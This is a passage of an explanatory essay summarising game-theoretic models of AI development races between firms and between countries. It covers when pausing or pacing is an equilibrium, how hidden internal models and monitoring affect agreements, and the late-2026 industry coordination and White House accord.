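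In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a similar situation as a game between two firms. Each firm can change its speed at any time, choosing anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a catastrophe with hazard rate λ, which may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

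If λ is constant, comparing the firms' two main options takes one line each. Relative to current profits, advancing together along the threshold is worth

1/(r − g(α−β)),

and racing together forever is worth

1/(r + λ − (α−β)).

If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), racing is worth more than pacing, so the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If λ is above that level, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by abandoning it while the other keeps to it.

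But racing may also be an equilibrium. If a rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to the threshold's pace gives up (1−g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard λ for a while. Racing is an equilibrium unless λ exceeds (1−g)α.

As an example with invented numbers, let α be 60 percent a year, β 50 percent and the discount rate 15 percent.

| Hazard rate above the threshold, per year | Equilibrium if safety advances at half of full speed | Equilibrium if safety advances at 80% of full speed |
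|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing | Racing |
| 2–5% | Racing | Racing or pacing |
| 5–12% | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 12–30% | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| Above 30% | Pacing | Pacing |

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier for firms because they give up less growth while waiting for it. Greater danger also makes restraint easier. When the hazard rate is low, firms race, even though racing forever is certain to end in catastrophe.

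In the middle rows, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. With a hazard rate of 10 percent and safety at half speed, pacing is worth 50 percent more to both firms than racing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other will certainly race. The threat of a race can also sustain pacing, because a firm that departs from the threshold would start a race that leaves both worse off.

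The agreement also has to come early enough. In this example, two equally advanced firms that have already passed the threshold would pause for up to 3.2 years to let safety catch up. If catching up would take longer, they prefer to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh don't solve a separate planner's problem, but a planner who cared only about the two firms' profits, and had to choose between pacing and racing from the threshold, would pace whenever pacing is an equilibrium. A planner who also counted the harm to everyone else would pace at lower hazard rates too. The most profitable cooperation isn't always safe. In some cases, including the example at a 10 percent hazard rate, firms that respond to each other's past behaviour can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

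The model leaves out part of the timing question because it assumes that safety advances at the same speed regardless of how much firms spend or which systems they can study. Firms therefore choose only how long to delay capability. If safety researchers needed systems beyond the threshold to make progress, a firm that stopped at the threshold would also keep the threshold from moving.

### What rivals can see

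All this assumes that each firm can see how advanced its rival is, but companies have internal models that outsiders don't see. If those models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, a firm can race for that long before its rival finds out, and it keeps the resulting lead even if the rival then races too.

In the example with safety at half speed and a hazard rate of 10 percent, pacing can last only if models stay hidden for no more than about 22 months. At a hazard rate of 6 percent, the limit is under five months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in evaluators who work inside companies, such as the research group METR, because they could report progress before release. Information about rivals lowers the risk in their model because firms can use it to respond when a rival breaks a promise, whereas it raises the risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, where teams choose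 only once.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows how far a race can go even with perfect information. Firms advance at full speed until they stop for good, and the danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. With the same profit rates as above, two firms that could agree on when to stop would do so when the hazard rate reached α − β, or 10 percent a year. In equilibrium, each stops only when it reaches α, or 60 percent a year. If the hazard rate starts at 5 percent a year and doubles every year, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent if the firms agree on when to stop and 55 percent if they don't.

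Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help in this model. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing would lead to catastrophe after one year on average, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. If a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to detect on average, the firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

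### A rival abroad

The strongest argument against slowing down is that a less careful developer may take the lead. Gan's first paper represented this rival as a 12-month deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock*, also a working paper by Gan, models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying the leader. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

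This conflicts with the common rule for the three labs. Under that rule, development takes 69 months, but the foreign rival would overtake them after about 14. The next table gives the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country.

| Policy | If danger ends when the first country finishes | If danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
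| Leader keeps 5% for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Leader slows only to stay under a monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

Early restraint by the leader can therefore help even while the follower races, but late restraint under a risk limit does harm because it lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous levels. However, the large benefits in the first column depend on Gan's assumption that the winner can end the danger from the other country's AI, for example through a defensive intervention.

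An agreement between the two countries could last longer than a pause by one, but only if each country prefers keeping the agreement to cheating. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 to an open race. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other country finds out in time to respond. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating worse on average than cooperating, although cheating would still succeed more than two-thirds of the time.

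The agreement breaks down after 18.9 months because by then the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months and monitoring would cost too much. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months.

These dates depend on values that Gan made up and doesn't present as estimates. They also assume that governments see less danger than the scenario contains. If governments see the scenario's full risks, an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing in response to cheating would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, and the follower knows this. Six months of safety research reduce the danger enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so the two countries can't sustain an agreement without cheaper monitoring.

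### Coordination in late 2026

Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported Amodei after he called for slower development in September 2026. Such support can matter in their model because, when racing and pacing are both equilibria, the outcome depends on what firms expect each other to do. But firms also need to be able to see whether their rivals keep their word. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the largest companies.

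The pauses that companies have made on their own in 2026 lasted weeks and bound nobody else. Gan's common rule would add 51 months to development at all three labs, and even the version that stays within the 12-month deadline would add a year.

The White House accord of September 29 covers more companies but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Making the four steps compulsory wouldn't change that incentive.

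The auditors could still make restraint easier if they told rival companies how advanced each lab's internal models were, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. The accord also has companies meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. An explicit agreement on the pace of research would raise similar questions. Gan argues that regulators can distinguish such an agreement from one on prices or output, but doesn't show that exempting it from antitrust law would be harmless.
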